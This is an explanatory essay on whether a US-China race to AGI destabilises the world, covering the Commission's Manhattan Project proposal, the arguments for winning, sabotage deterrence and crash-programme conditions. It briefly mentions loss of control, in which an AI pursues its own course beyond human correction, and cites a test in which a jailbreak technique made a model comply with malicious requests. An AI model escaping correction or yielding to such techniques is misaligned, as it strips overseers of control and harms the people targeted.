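# Does racing to artificial general intelligence destabilise the world? The dispute over a Manhattan Project for AGI

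## What an AGI race is and the terms of the dispute

An AGI race is a contest to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Two statements frame the dispute over such a race between the United States and China. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs, to race to AGI. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that such a programme would invite attack and that China would not wait for it to succeed. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of the data company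 Scale AI.

### From AGI to superintelligence

The recommendation and the warning concern slightly different technologies. Hendrycks and his co-authors write about superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they describe the Commission's proposal as a plan to build it. The Commission had asked for AGI, but its definition makes the two easy to equate, because it begins with systems as good as or better than humans in all cognitive domains and ends with systems that would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a less demanding definition, under which AGI need only match the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The same system could therefore count as AGI under one definition and fall well short under another,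 which helps explain why a few people maintain that AGI has already arrived while many others expect it within a decade.

Writers link AGI to superintelligence through the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. AI research is a cognitive task, so a system that matches capable humans at most such tasks can probably do it, and the system's owners can make copies. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it, which would nominally equal the labour of a million researchers working around the clock. They do not assume that progress would speed up a millionfold, but they note that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of AI development into a year, with each generation of systems designing the next.

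The gap between a million and ten leaves room for doubt. Sceptics cited by Rendall and colleagues, including the political scientist James Fearon, reply that even the most brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice. That objection applies more to factories and armed forces than to software research, so it may limit what a superintelligence could do in its first years without preventing anyone from building one. Still, in a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. These are opinions about something nobody has observed, so they cannot settle whether the feedback would be strong enough.

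The stakes of the race depend on the same step. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one state to override every rival's defences, including its nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser superiority that leaves nuclear deterrence intact. For example, an AI-built cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure would give its owner sweeping power, but the victim could still launch its missiles. Large numbers of human-level AIs might greatly strengthen an economy or an army without cancelling anyone's deterrent. Writers who think the first country to AGI could dictate terms to the rest usually have superintelligence in mind. Their argument holds only if AGI leads quickly to superintelligence, superintelligence yields a decisive advantage, and the leader keeps that advantage. Evidence that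 AGI is near does not by itself support any of these claims.

Luong (2026) points out in *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the same Commission, that the Chinese term often translated into English as "artificial general intelligence" refers in Chinese documents to broadly capable AI. The term does not imply that the AI equals human intelligence, and Chinese planners attach it to goals such as higher manufacturing productivity. A Chinese policy document that promotes "AGI" is therefore weak evidence that Beijing is running the race the Commission described.

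### The companies and the governments behind them

The main competitors are companies. The American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. The American companies spend far more. Luong cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that four American technology giants invested at least $350 billion in AI capital in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, although Bank of America put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion. In her comparison of that year's training runs, the largest American one, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 33 times as much computation as the largest Chinese one, for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Chinese laboratories have nonetheless stayed close behind. Most of them publish their models' weights, the learned parameters that allow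 anyone to run and modify a model, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret.

The American and Chinese governments take part in the race but do not control it. Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, though it has loosened those controls more than once. Chinese authorities subsidise the use of AI models, and Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half. Luong leaves open whether China's preference for open models is a strategic choice or an adaptation to the shortage of chips. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), by contrast, calls the release of open weights a deliberate Chinese strategy to expand global dependence, backed by state policy and capital. The committee was arguing for American countermeasures, so its reading of Beijing's motives deserves some caution.

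The AI competition between the United States and China differs greatly from the nuclear arms race. The American and Soviet governments owned their warheads, kept the designs secret and did not sell them to each other's businesses. By contrast, the House committee found Chinese open-weight models already in wide use across the American economy, and it attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. Companies in each country compete with each other as well as with the foreign rival. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI capability can't be counted like aircraft or missiles, because the tests are imprecise and frequently mislead. They also see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That may be changing, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Research* catalogue lists a November 2026 bulletin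 on proposed Chinese rules to restrict exports of frontier AI models.

### Terms from the nuclear age

Much of the vocabulary of the dispute comes from nuclear strategy and the study of war. One example is the "security dilemma", in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. If a government buries its largest data centres to protect them from bombing, its motive may be wholly defensive, but a rival that will soon be unable to stop the project has a reason to act sooner or to bury its own data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think that even rumours of such construction could have this effect. The dilemma is worse because AI is hard to measure, and a government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is has little to reassure it.

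Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The standard example is a missile submarine on patrol, which could still fire its missiles if an attacker destroyed every silo and airfield on land.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first, even in a crisis. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which both weapons and defences can undermine. A missile shield too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so its owner has more reason to strike first, and the rival has more reason to act before the shield is ready. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences for this reason. The fear about AI is that a system able to find submarines in the open ocean, locate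 mobile launchers or direct a near-perfect missile shield would likewise remove the threat of retaliation. Rendall and colleagues add that mere belief in such a system might make states quicker to strike in a crisis, whether or not it worked.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an enemy attack believed to be imminent, as when a government sees its rival fuelling missiles for launch and fires first. A preventive attack is meant to stop a threat that is expected to grow later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall two proposals for preventive attacks that nobody carried out: the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to halt its rise, and American officials in the early 1960s considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

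Most writers who speak of "pre-emptive" attacks on AI projects are describing preventive ones, because the threat is not yet imminent. Hendrycks and colleagues use both words for much the same act. They write of "preventive sabotage" when introducing their own scheme and of a facility "vulnerable to preemptive attack" when criticising the Commission's. In both passages the target is a project that may become a grave threat but has not yet produced the feared system, such as a data centre still training a model.

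The difference affects how likely an attack is. A government that expects to be attacked within hours believes that war has already come, and it loses by waiting. A government considering prevention would have to choose certain war now to avoid a weakness that may never come, and in the meantime it can spy, negotiate or speed up its own programme. An intelligence explosion would make the two situations more alike by leaving less time for those alternatives. Rendall and colleagues therefore judge preventive war especially likely if a rival's leading AI systems were visibly undergoing such an explosion.

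### The four positions

The Commission's recommendation reflects the view that the United States must win the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defended that view more fully in June 2024. According to Rendall and colleagues, he feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and he wanted an American lead large enough that Washington could give up part of it for safety and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

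Hendrycks and colleagues disagree, arguing that a bid for monopoly invites sabotage. They propose to turn the threat of sabotage into a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Other critics, including Rendall and colleagues, argue that racing defeats its own purpose, and some of them model the race as a game between two states. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers for a country that races: a rival may overtake it, the race may start a war, or haste may lead to loss of control, where an AI system pursues its own course and people can no longer correct or stop it. A country that lost control in this way would gain nothing from finishing first.

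The remaining position is that there is no single race to win. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Garrison Lovely reported that the Commission's 793-page report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He argued that the Commission had offered no evidence that China was racing, though he did not claim that China was holding back. Luong describes two theories of how a country leads in AI, one based on building a breakthrough model and the other on diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy and armed forces. If the two countries are pursuing different goals, there is no single answer to who is ahead. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise examines several mechanisms by which either country might gain or lose power as AGI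 develops.

These positions overlap and do not divide neatly into a camp for racing and a camp against it. Advocates of winning and theorists of sabotage largely agree that being first would be decisive. The sabotage argument depends on this, because a rival would hardly risk attacking a nuclear-armed state to prevent a modest or temporary lead. If being first brought only a small advantage, both arguments would be weaker. The danger of losing control would remain, because a misaligned system could do great harm even if no state could have used it to dominate the others.

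They also disagree about whether a rival would attack. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to resort to sabotage by default, because data centres are exposed and cyberattacks are relatively easy. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over activity that looks harmless, although they do not rule it out. This disagreement stems from different readings of nuclear history. One is that rivals who cannot protect themselves from each other settle into a wary stalemate. The other is that the stalemate relied on weapons that each side could count and understand, which is not true of AI.

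Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to establish its lead before Washington and Beijing agreed to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues regard a voluntary halt as ineffective without verification, since each government would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect the threat of sabotage to give both sides a reason to accept inspections. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring a ban requires, but they think joint research on AI safety might succeed where other kinds of agreement fail.

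## The case that the United States must win

The case for winning begins with what might happen if China won. Aschenbrenner made it most fully in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, came to a similar conclusion. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which has since turned the idea into detailed policy proposals. In terms that both men would probably accept, the argument runs as follows:

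1. Superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. Someone will build it, and China is able to compete to be first.
3. An authoritarian state that had it would use it to entrench its own rule and dominate others.
4. The United States and its allies can hold a lead.
5. Therefore the democracies must be first.

Aschenbrenner expects the leader in superintelligence to completely dominate everyone else. Amodei writes of "powerful AI" and would settle for a clear advantage, even a temporary one, so his case could hold despite some doubts that would undermine Aschenbrenner's.

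### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner's claim about military advantage depends on speed. He pictures superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would also automate physical labour, so the leading country could build enormous numbers of drones and missile interceptors.

He illustrates the effect with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and ample time to dig in. Attackers normally need three to five times the defenders' numbers in such conditions. But the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a ground war of 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He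 attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, tank sights and early stealth aircraft. If superintelligence compressed a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would give a similar advantage.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison supports only a claim about conventional war. Aschenbrenner argues separately that the advantage would also work against nuclear deterrents. He imagines sensors that could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile.

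James Fearon rejects this part of the case in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, commissioned by the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that a disarming strike would be too complex to rely on and impossible to test beforehand, and that the defender could respond with decoys, unpredictable movements and other ways of delivering warheads. Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down, but argues that the leader would not need godlike inventions to win. That argument is stronger for conventional war, where destroying 95 per cent of the enemy's tanks is enough to win, than for nuclear war, where the surviving 5 per cent of warheads could still destroy the attacker's largest cities.

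Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, offers a more modest example. In April the company gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Firefox's developers then fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure. The episode is good evidence that early access is valuable. But defenders patched the holes once they had the tool, so the advantage looks more like a head start than lasting dominance.

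### Whether someone will build it

In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that China could catch up with the United States if and when the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) recognised the importance of AGI. China could do so by building more than the United States and stealing what it could not invent. He did not claim that China was already racing, and he rated its best models as comparable, at most, to those of second-tier American laboratories.

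Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would, and over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. China could also make 7-nanometre-class chips, the generation Nvidia used for its A100. He estimated that Huawei's version gave a third to a half as much performance for the money, but thought Beijing could bear the cost because making the chips is only a small part of a data centre's cost. American laboratories had better algorithms, and in a few years that advantage might be worth as much as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. However, he considered their security so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms, or even the weights of a finished model.

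Critics have answered that China's ability to race does not show that it has decided to. Lovely's complaint that the Commission had shown no evidence of such a decision applies here too. The essay *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and calls his account "performative", meaning that describing AI as a struggle for national survival helps to bring that struggle about.

Aschenbrenner replies by comparing China with Google, which looked far behind when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 but was a serious rival a year and a half later. He thinks the United States should assume that it will face an all-out Chinese effort. This is a reasonable basis for harmless precautions, such as better security at American laboratories, but declaring a race for dominance could provoke that effort.

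Anthropic now presents the effort as a fact. In Senate testimony that December, Chhabra (2025) said on the company's behalf that the CCP wanted "run-the-table dominance" of the most critical technologies. Anthropic points to the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put into AI and semiconductors. Spending on that scale shows ambition, but a government that wanted better factories and its own supply of chips might spend in much the same way.

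Aschenbrenner calls it fanciful to hope that the two governments could agree by treaty not to build superintelligence, because he thinks such a treaty would be unstable. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable. They left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could have escaped retaliation by secretly building more. A world with no nuclear weapons would be far less stable, because the first country to cheat would have a monopoly. He thinks an AI treaty would carry the same risk, since a secret programme could reach superintelligence a few months early and leave everyone else behind. This argument depends on his claim that a lead of a few months would be militarily decisive. If it were not, a country that cheated would gain less, and the treaty would be easier to keep.

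### What an authoritarian state would do with it

Every dictator has needed other people to enforce his orders, and those people could refuse or rebel. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence would end this dependence. Robotic soldiers and police would obey a single leader, AI systems would assess each citizen for dissent, and near-perfect lie detection would expose anyone who concealed it. Dictatorships have always ended eventually, but one with these tools might not. Aschenbrenner is unsure which values are right, so he wants to preserve the experimentation and competition through which societies correct their mistakes. He does not base the argument on American values being better.

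The evidence that Beijing would use AI for repression is fairly strong, because it already does so. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. Anthropic also notes that China has exported such technology to other autocracies.

The evidence about foreign domination is weaker. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay criticising Amodei, points out that "authoritarian" describes how a state governs its own people, not how aggressive it is towards other countries. Amodei accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by the CCP.

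Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know Beijing's intentions and that a CCP with superintelligence might leave other countries alone. But he cites the party's designs on Taiwan and its wish for a China-centred world order, and he thinks the record of dictators is too poor to take the risk. This reasoning relies more on the size of the possible loss than on its likelihood, so it can justify precautions even if the loss is unlikely. Chinese leaders could apply the same reasoning to the United States, a powerful rival whose future intentions they cannot know and whose leading AI companies openly say they want an advantage over China.

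Some American critics do not trust their own government with this power either. Current Affairs, the magazine that first published the essay, objected that Amodei was helping to arm a president who, in its account, had just invaded one sovereign country and was trying to starve another. Amodei tried to address this kind of worry in a January 2026 essay, which, as The Decoder reported, argued that democracies should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The principle is sound, but it depends on a government being willing to follow it after gaining the advantage.

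### Chip controls as the means of holding a lead

Export controls are the main way to keep China behind. They target "compute", the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models, because models improve with more of it. American firms design the most capable AI chips, and firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply much of the manufacturing and equipment. Washington and its allies can therefore restrict sales of both finished chips and the machines that make them. The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits, and China cannot obtain them.

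Amodei (2025) called for strong controls in a *Wall Street Journal* article he co-wrote that January, and told the incoming Trump administration that it could establish a historic advantage. Anthropic's 2026 paper cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The paper also cites an estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Anthropic believes that such restrictions, together with measures against copying American models, could secure a 12-to-24-month lead in frontier capabilities by 2028.

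A common objection is that controls push China to develop its own chips. Anthropic answers that Beijing was already trying to, having begun its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national semiconductor fund years before the restrictions. Another objection is that controls might force Chinese laboratories to become more efficient. The company replies that better algorithms multiply the value of compute without replacing it, and that finding them takes many experiments that also use compute. It expects a lead in chips to produce a lead in algorithms too as AI systems take over more of the research.

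These are reasonable answers, but the results so far are mixed. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", but it also says that Chinese laboratories are not far behind, and it cites estimates that put the best American models at least several months ahead. It attributes the narrow gap to smuggling, to Chinese firms' use of data centres abroad, and to distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. There is evidence for each. American prosecutors, for example, have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Still, nobody can know how far behind Chinese laboratories would fall until somebody closes these workarounds. Anthropic also competes with those laboratories, which gives it a commercial interest in the policy.

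Aschenbrenner had less faith in chips. In 2024 he thought it quite possible that China would make enough of them within a few years, and he looked mainly to American algorithms, and to better security at the laboratories, to preserve a lead. Chip controls cannot protect a lead in algorithms, because spies can steal them. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* also argues that new model designs keep producing surprises that no amount of investment can rule out. If a new design sharply reduced the compute that a frontier model needs, an 11-to-1 advantage in chips might matter much less.

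### Spending the lead on safety and a settlement

Aschenbrenner values a lead partly because the leader can give some of it up. He expects an intelligence explosion to be dangerous even for the country that is ahead, because researchers will have to control systems much more capable than themselves. They may need to stop for six months in the middle of it, or move a large share of their computing power from capabilities to safety research. A country two years ahead can do this without losing its lead, but he expects a country only two months ahead to rush through with no margin for error.

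Anthropic also argues that if Chinese models are close behind, firms will hurry their releases and governments will hesitate to pass safety rules. The company has evidence that Chinese developers are currently less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, and one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The test measured resistance to misuse, so it is weak evidence of which country would be better at controlling a superintelligence.

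However, a lead over China belongs to several American companies that are also racing one another. In the RAND collection, Miles Brundage observes that developers' published reports now describe external testing that lasts days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for many months. He attributes the change partly to more mature safety procedures and partly to competition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each stated in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. A two-year national lead would do little to encourage caution if the leading company were only two months ahead of the next one. Aschenbrenner's wider proposal for a state-led project would change this, but his argument for a lead does not by itself include a way to make the companies slow down.

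As a domestic remedy, Amodei argued in June 2026 that governments should require independent testing of powerful models and have the power to block those that pose unacceptable risks, according to *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026). Such a rule would bind every American developer equally, and the delay would be easier to accept if the United States had a comfortable lead over China.

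Both men also want to use the lead to negotiate a settlement. Aschenbrenner would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, and then offer China and other adversaries a deal. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a guarantee that Washington would not interfere in their affairs. He thinks they would accept because they would know they could not win. His model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which the United States offered help with civilian nuclear power to countries that agreed not to build weapons.

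In Amodei's version, which he calls an "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, develop AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority while offering the technology's benefits to a growing group of countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off taking the same offer than competing. Amodei hopes that this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position that democracies enjoyed at the end of the Cold War. He is not confident that it will, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy or peace, so he believes democracies must work for that outcome.

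The Chinese government would see the two offers very differently. Aschenbrenner promises non-interference, while Amodei hopes that democracies will provide information and AI services that autocracies cannot block, and that dissidents will use them against repressive governments. If the Chinese government expected Amodei's outcome, it would have little reason to trust Aschenbrenner's promise, and might prefer to keep competing or to disrupt the American programme. Aschenbrenner expects strong incentives for first strikes in the early stages, and he offers the deal partly to avert a last attempt at sabotage. But he would make the offer only once an American victory was clear, and China would have the most reason to act before then. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the entente strategy contrary to American national security interests.

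### The official version

The Trump administration has also adopted the language of winning, but it defines the prize differently. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July under the heading "Winning the Race", opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. In a preface, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The introduction compares the contest to the space race and promises a simultaneous industrial revolution, information revolution and renaissance.

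The plan's introduction states that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, but it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. This claim about market share could be true even if no system ever gave anyone a decisive advantage. Much of the plan accordingly concerns ordinary economic policy, such as removing regulations, speeding up permits for data centres and power supplies, and persuading cautious industries like healthcare to adopt AI. The White House also wants American developers to release open-weight models, because businesses and researchers around the world may come to depend on them. Aschenbrenner advised nearly the opposite, since he wanted to lock down American laboratories before their most important discoveries leaked.

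On chips, the plan combines restriction with promotion. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls, Creative Enforcement* (2025) reported that the administration wanted to close gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and explore using location verification features on advanced chips to check that they had not ended up in countries of concern. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *What the New White House AI Action Plan and Executive Order Mean*, also lists closer monitoring of buyers in high-risk regions and work with allies to stop chips reaching China through third countries.

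At the same time, the administration wants other countries to build on American technology. CNAS (2025) describes this as a marked change from President Biden's approach, which relied heavily on restricting exports and ended in a January 2025 framework of worldwide rules that angered allies. Trump rescinded the framework and announced large AI deals with Gulf states. Wider sales could strengthen American influence, but they also put more chips in places where Chinese companies might rent or divert them. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on the aim of the race, since every foreign data centre full of American chips enlarges the American ecosystem but could also help a rival reach superintelligence.

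Anthropic's position is now between those of the White House and Aschenbrenner. It considers the intelligence of the best models the most important part of the contest, but it also counts domestic adoption, worldwide distribution and political resilience. It warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. This is a significant retreat from the claim that a short lead could decide the contest permanently, although the company's recommendations remain almost as urgent.

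### Speed as a source of stability

In the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues for moving quickly, regardless of which country comes first. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments can tell that something important is coming but not how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If uncertainty causes miscalculation, a shorter period of it should be safer.

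She also expects AGI itself to help, as a prediction tool that could estimate how a blockade would affect a country's domestic politics or how likely a local conflict was to spread. Governments and companies would keep their own systems but agree on common methods of testing and reporting. If rivals' systems gave similar forecasts of a military move's consequences, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

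Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to see roughly how far their rivals have progressed. They would not need access to each other's models, but they would need signs such as published evaluations, the size of training runs and the energy use of data centres. She admits that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, because a country that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage. She answers that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake, so they could open up in small steps that each can verify. She also accepts that AI systems will sometimes give false answers and that leaders may trust them too much, and she wants armed forces to test the systems early and agree on what to do when they fail.

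Brundage, whose chapter follows hers, thinks speed is the problem. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that people now do on them, better and more cheaply. He doubts that anyone can make such systems safe at that pace while companies and countries are cutting corners to stay ahead. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the fast development she has in mind may be much slower than the kind that worries him. The volume's editors think the disagreement may depend on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely.

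Racing probably does destabilise the world, at least in the form Aschenbrenner wants. He would hide the laboratories' work from foreign governments and involve the military and the intelligence agencies, so a rival would see rapid progress without being able to judge it. Faster development would also make estimates of a rival's position go out of date sooner. Kreps's argument therefore gives little support to a secret race for dominance, although it does give Washington a reason to publish more about what its companies can do.

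## What a Manhattan Project for AGI would be

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Its definition of AGI did not separate human-level from superhuman ability, so Congress could not have used it to judge when the programme had succeeded. The proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's report, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

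### What the Commission asked for

The Commission named two measures. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. A company can build a data centre more easily with a contract lasting several years than with funding that needs a new vote every year. The secretary of defense would also give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a "DX rating", the highest grade in the system that puts government orders ahead of other customers' orders.

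The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that the rating would not let the government seize private property, but would put it first in line for every AI chip Nvidia sold. The same priority would apply to chips already running in American data centres, AI companies' models, and electrical transformers. Ball thought this came close to command-and-control power over anything officials considered necessary for the race.

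The Commission did not propose a budget, a director or a deadline. It spoke of public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy, according to Tong's Reuters report, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, suggested that faster permits for data centres might be one example. Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as he said the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had. He said the Commission had left the details to the executive branch.

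On this account, the programme would be government purchasing on a very large scale. Several companies could keep developing their own models, with public money and priority access to supplies, so the programme would be much less centralised than its name suggests.

Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. He addressed who should own AGI but not whether any owner could control it. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said he would worry more about complacency while China surged ahead than about a lack of regulation.

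### The evidence behind the recommendation

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the Commission's report, argued that whichever country led in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, would tip the balance of power in its favour and reap economic benefits for decades. The Commission then compared the two countries on four inputs to AI. It judged that the United States and its partners were ahead in advanced chips, that the United States led in total computing power and in models, and that each country had some advantages in data. It added that China was advancing quickly and had found ways around some export controls.

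These findings give reason for concern about a capable competitor, but they do not show that China was trying to build AGI, and an American lead in three of the four inputs is an odd reason to start an emergency programme. Many others shared Lovely's complaint about the missing evidence. Ball, who considered the Commission well respected in Washington, found that the report neither justified the proposal nor discussed how it would work.

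Ball suspected that some of the commissioners had inserted the passage to see how people would react. He pointed to its unusual wording, which said AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted the same verb at the time, but the Commission's executive summary has "surpass", so somebody probably corrected the text. Kuiken said in his interview that he had put the idea to his fellow commissioners himself, which gives Ball's guess a little support. But all the commissioners voted for the report, and its wording is weak evidence of how seriously they took the proposal.

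Helberg gave Reuters a more direct reason: "China is racing towards AGI." The published story cites no evidence from him for this claim. He was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to the American military and could expect to benefit from such a programme.

Kuiken had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress would surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they had thought. His reasoning did not depend on knowing what Beijing had decided. When DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model in January 2025, two months after the report, it seemed to support his view. The release showed that American observers could underestimate Chinese engineers, but not that the Chinese state had begun a crash programme. A policy of assuming the worst also gives Congress no way to tell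 when the assumption is wrong.

The Commission soon turned to other priorities. Its *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) made 28 recommendations, and the first was to create a federal body to bring together tools such as export controls and sanctions, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken explained that decisions on those tools stalled among middle-ranking officials in several departments. The closest proposal to a new crash programme was for quantum technology. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) quotes a passage that mentions AI only in parentheses, on the rewards for "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)".

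The Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published that November, made AI prominent again but with a different emphasis. One chapter covers how China turns data into economic and military assets, and another covers its attempt to control every layer of AI technology, from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) identified AI, chips and data security as the main concerns of the report, which contains 30 recommendations. Kuiken, by then vice chair, had already told Reuters in August that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation, in remarks relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). Luong's staff paper still used the 2024 definition of AGI in March 2026, although racing to acquire AGI was no longer the Commission's top recommendation.

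### When a crash programme can work

Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, asked how anyone could tell when AGI research had reached the point where more money would speed it up. They observed that the American government could have spent 40 per cent of GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and still not have had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was too immature. By 1942 physicists had divided the problem into separate tasks, such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives, that engineers could work on at the same time.

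Levin and Maas call this a difference in "surface area", meaning how easily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. A problem with little surface area may need a series of theoretical discoveries, each depending on the one before, and hiring thousands more researchers will not speed them up much. As the surface area grows, progress becomes easier to buy. The field reaches what they call the "runway" when spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project could bring AGI within a few years.

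They thought in 2020 that AI had probably not reached the runway, though researchers might already have had the ideas they needed and only had to build larger systems. There might also never be a runway, if one unexpected discovery suddenly turned existing technology into AGI. In that case a crash programme would have little to do before the discovery and would come too late after it.

They suggested six signs that would help governments judge:

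- researchers have divided the work into sub-problems whose solutions would add up to AGI;
- they can estimate how much performance improves with more data, computing power and training time;
- progress depends more on equipment than on rare individual insight;
- several promising approaches can proceed in parallel;
- experiments give quick results;
- well-informed companies and governments begin to behave as if AGI were within reach.

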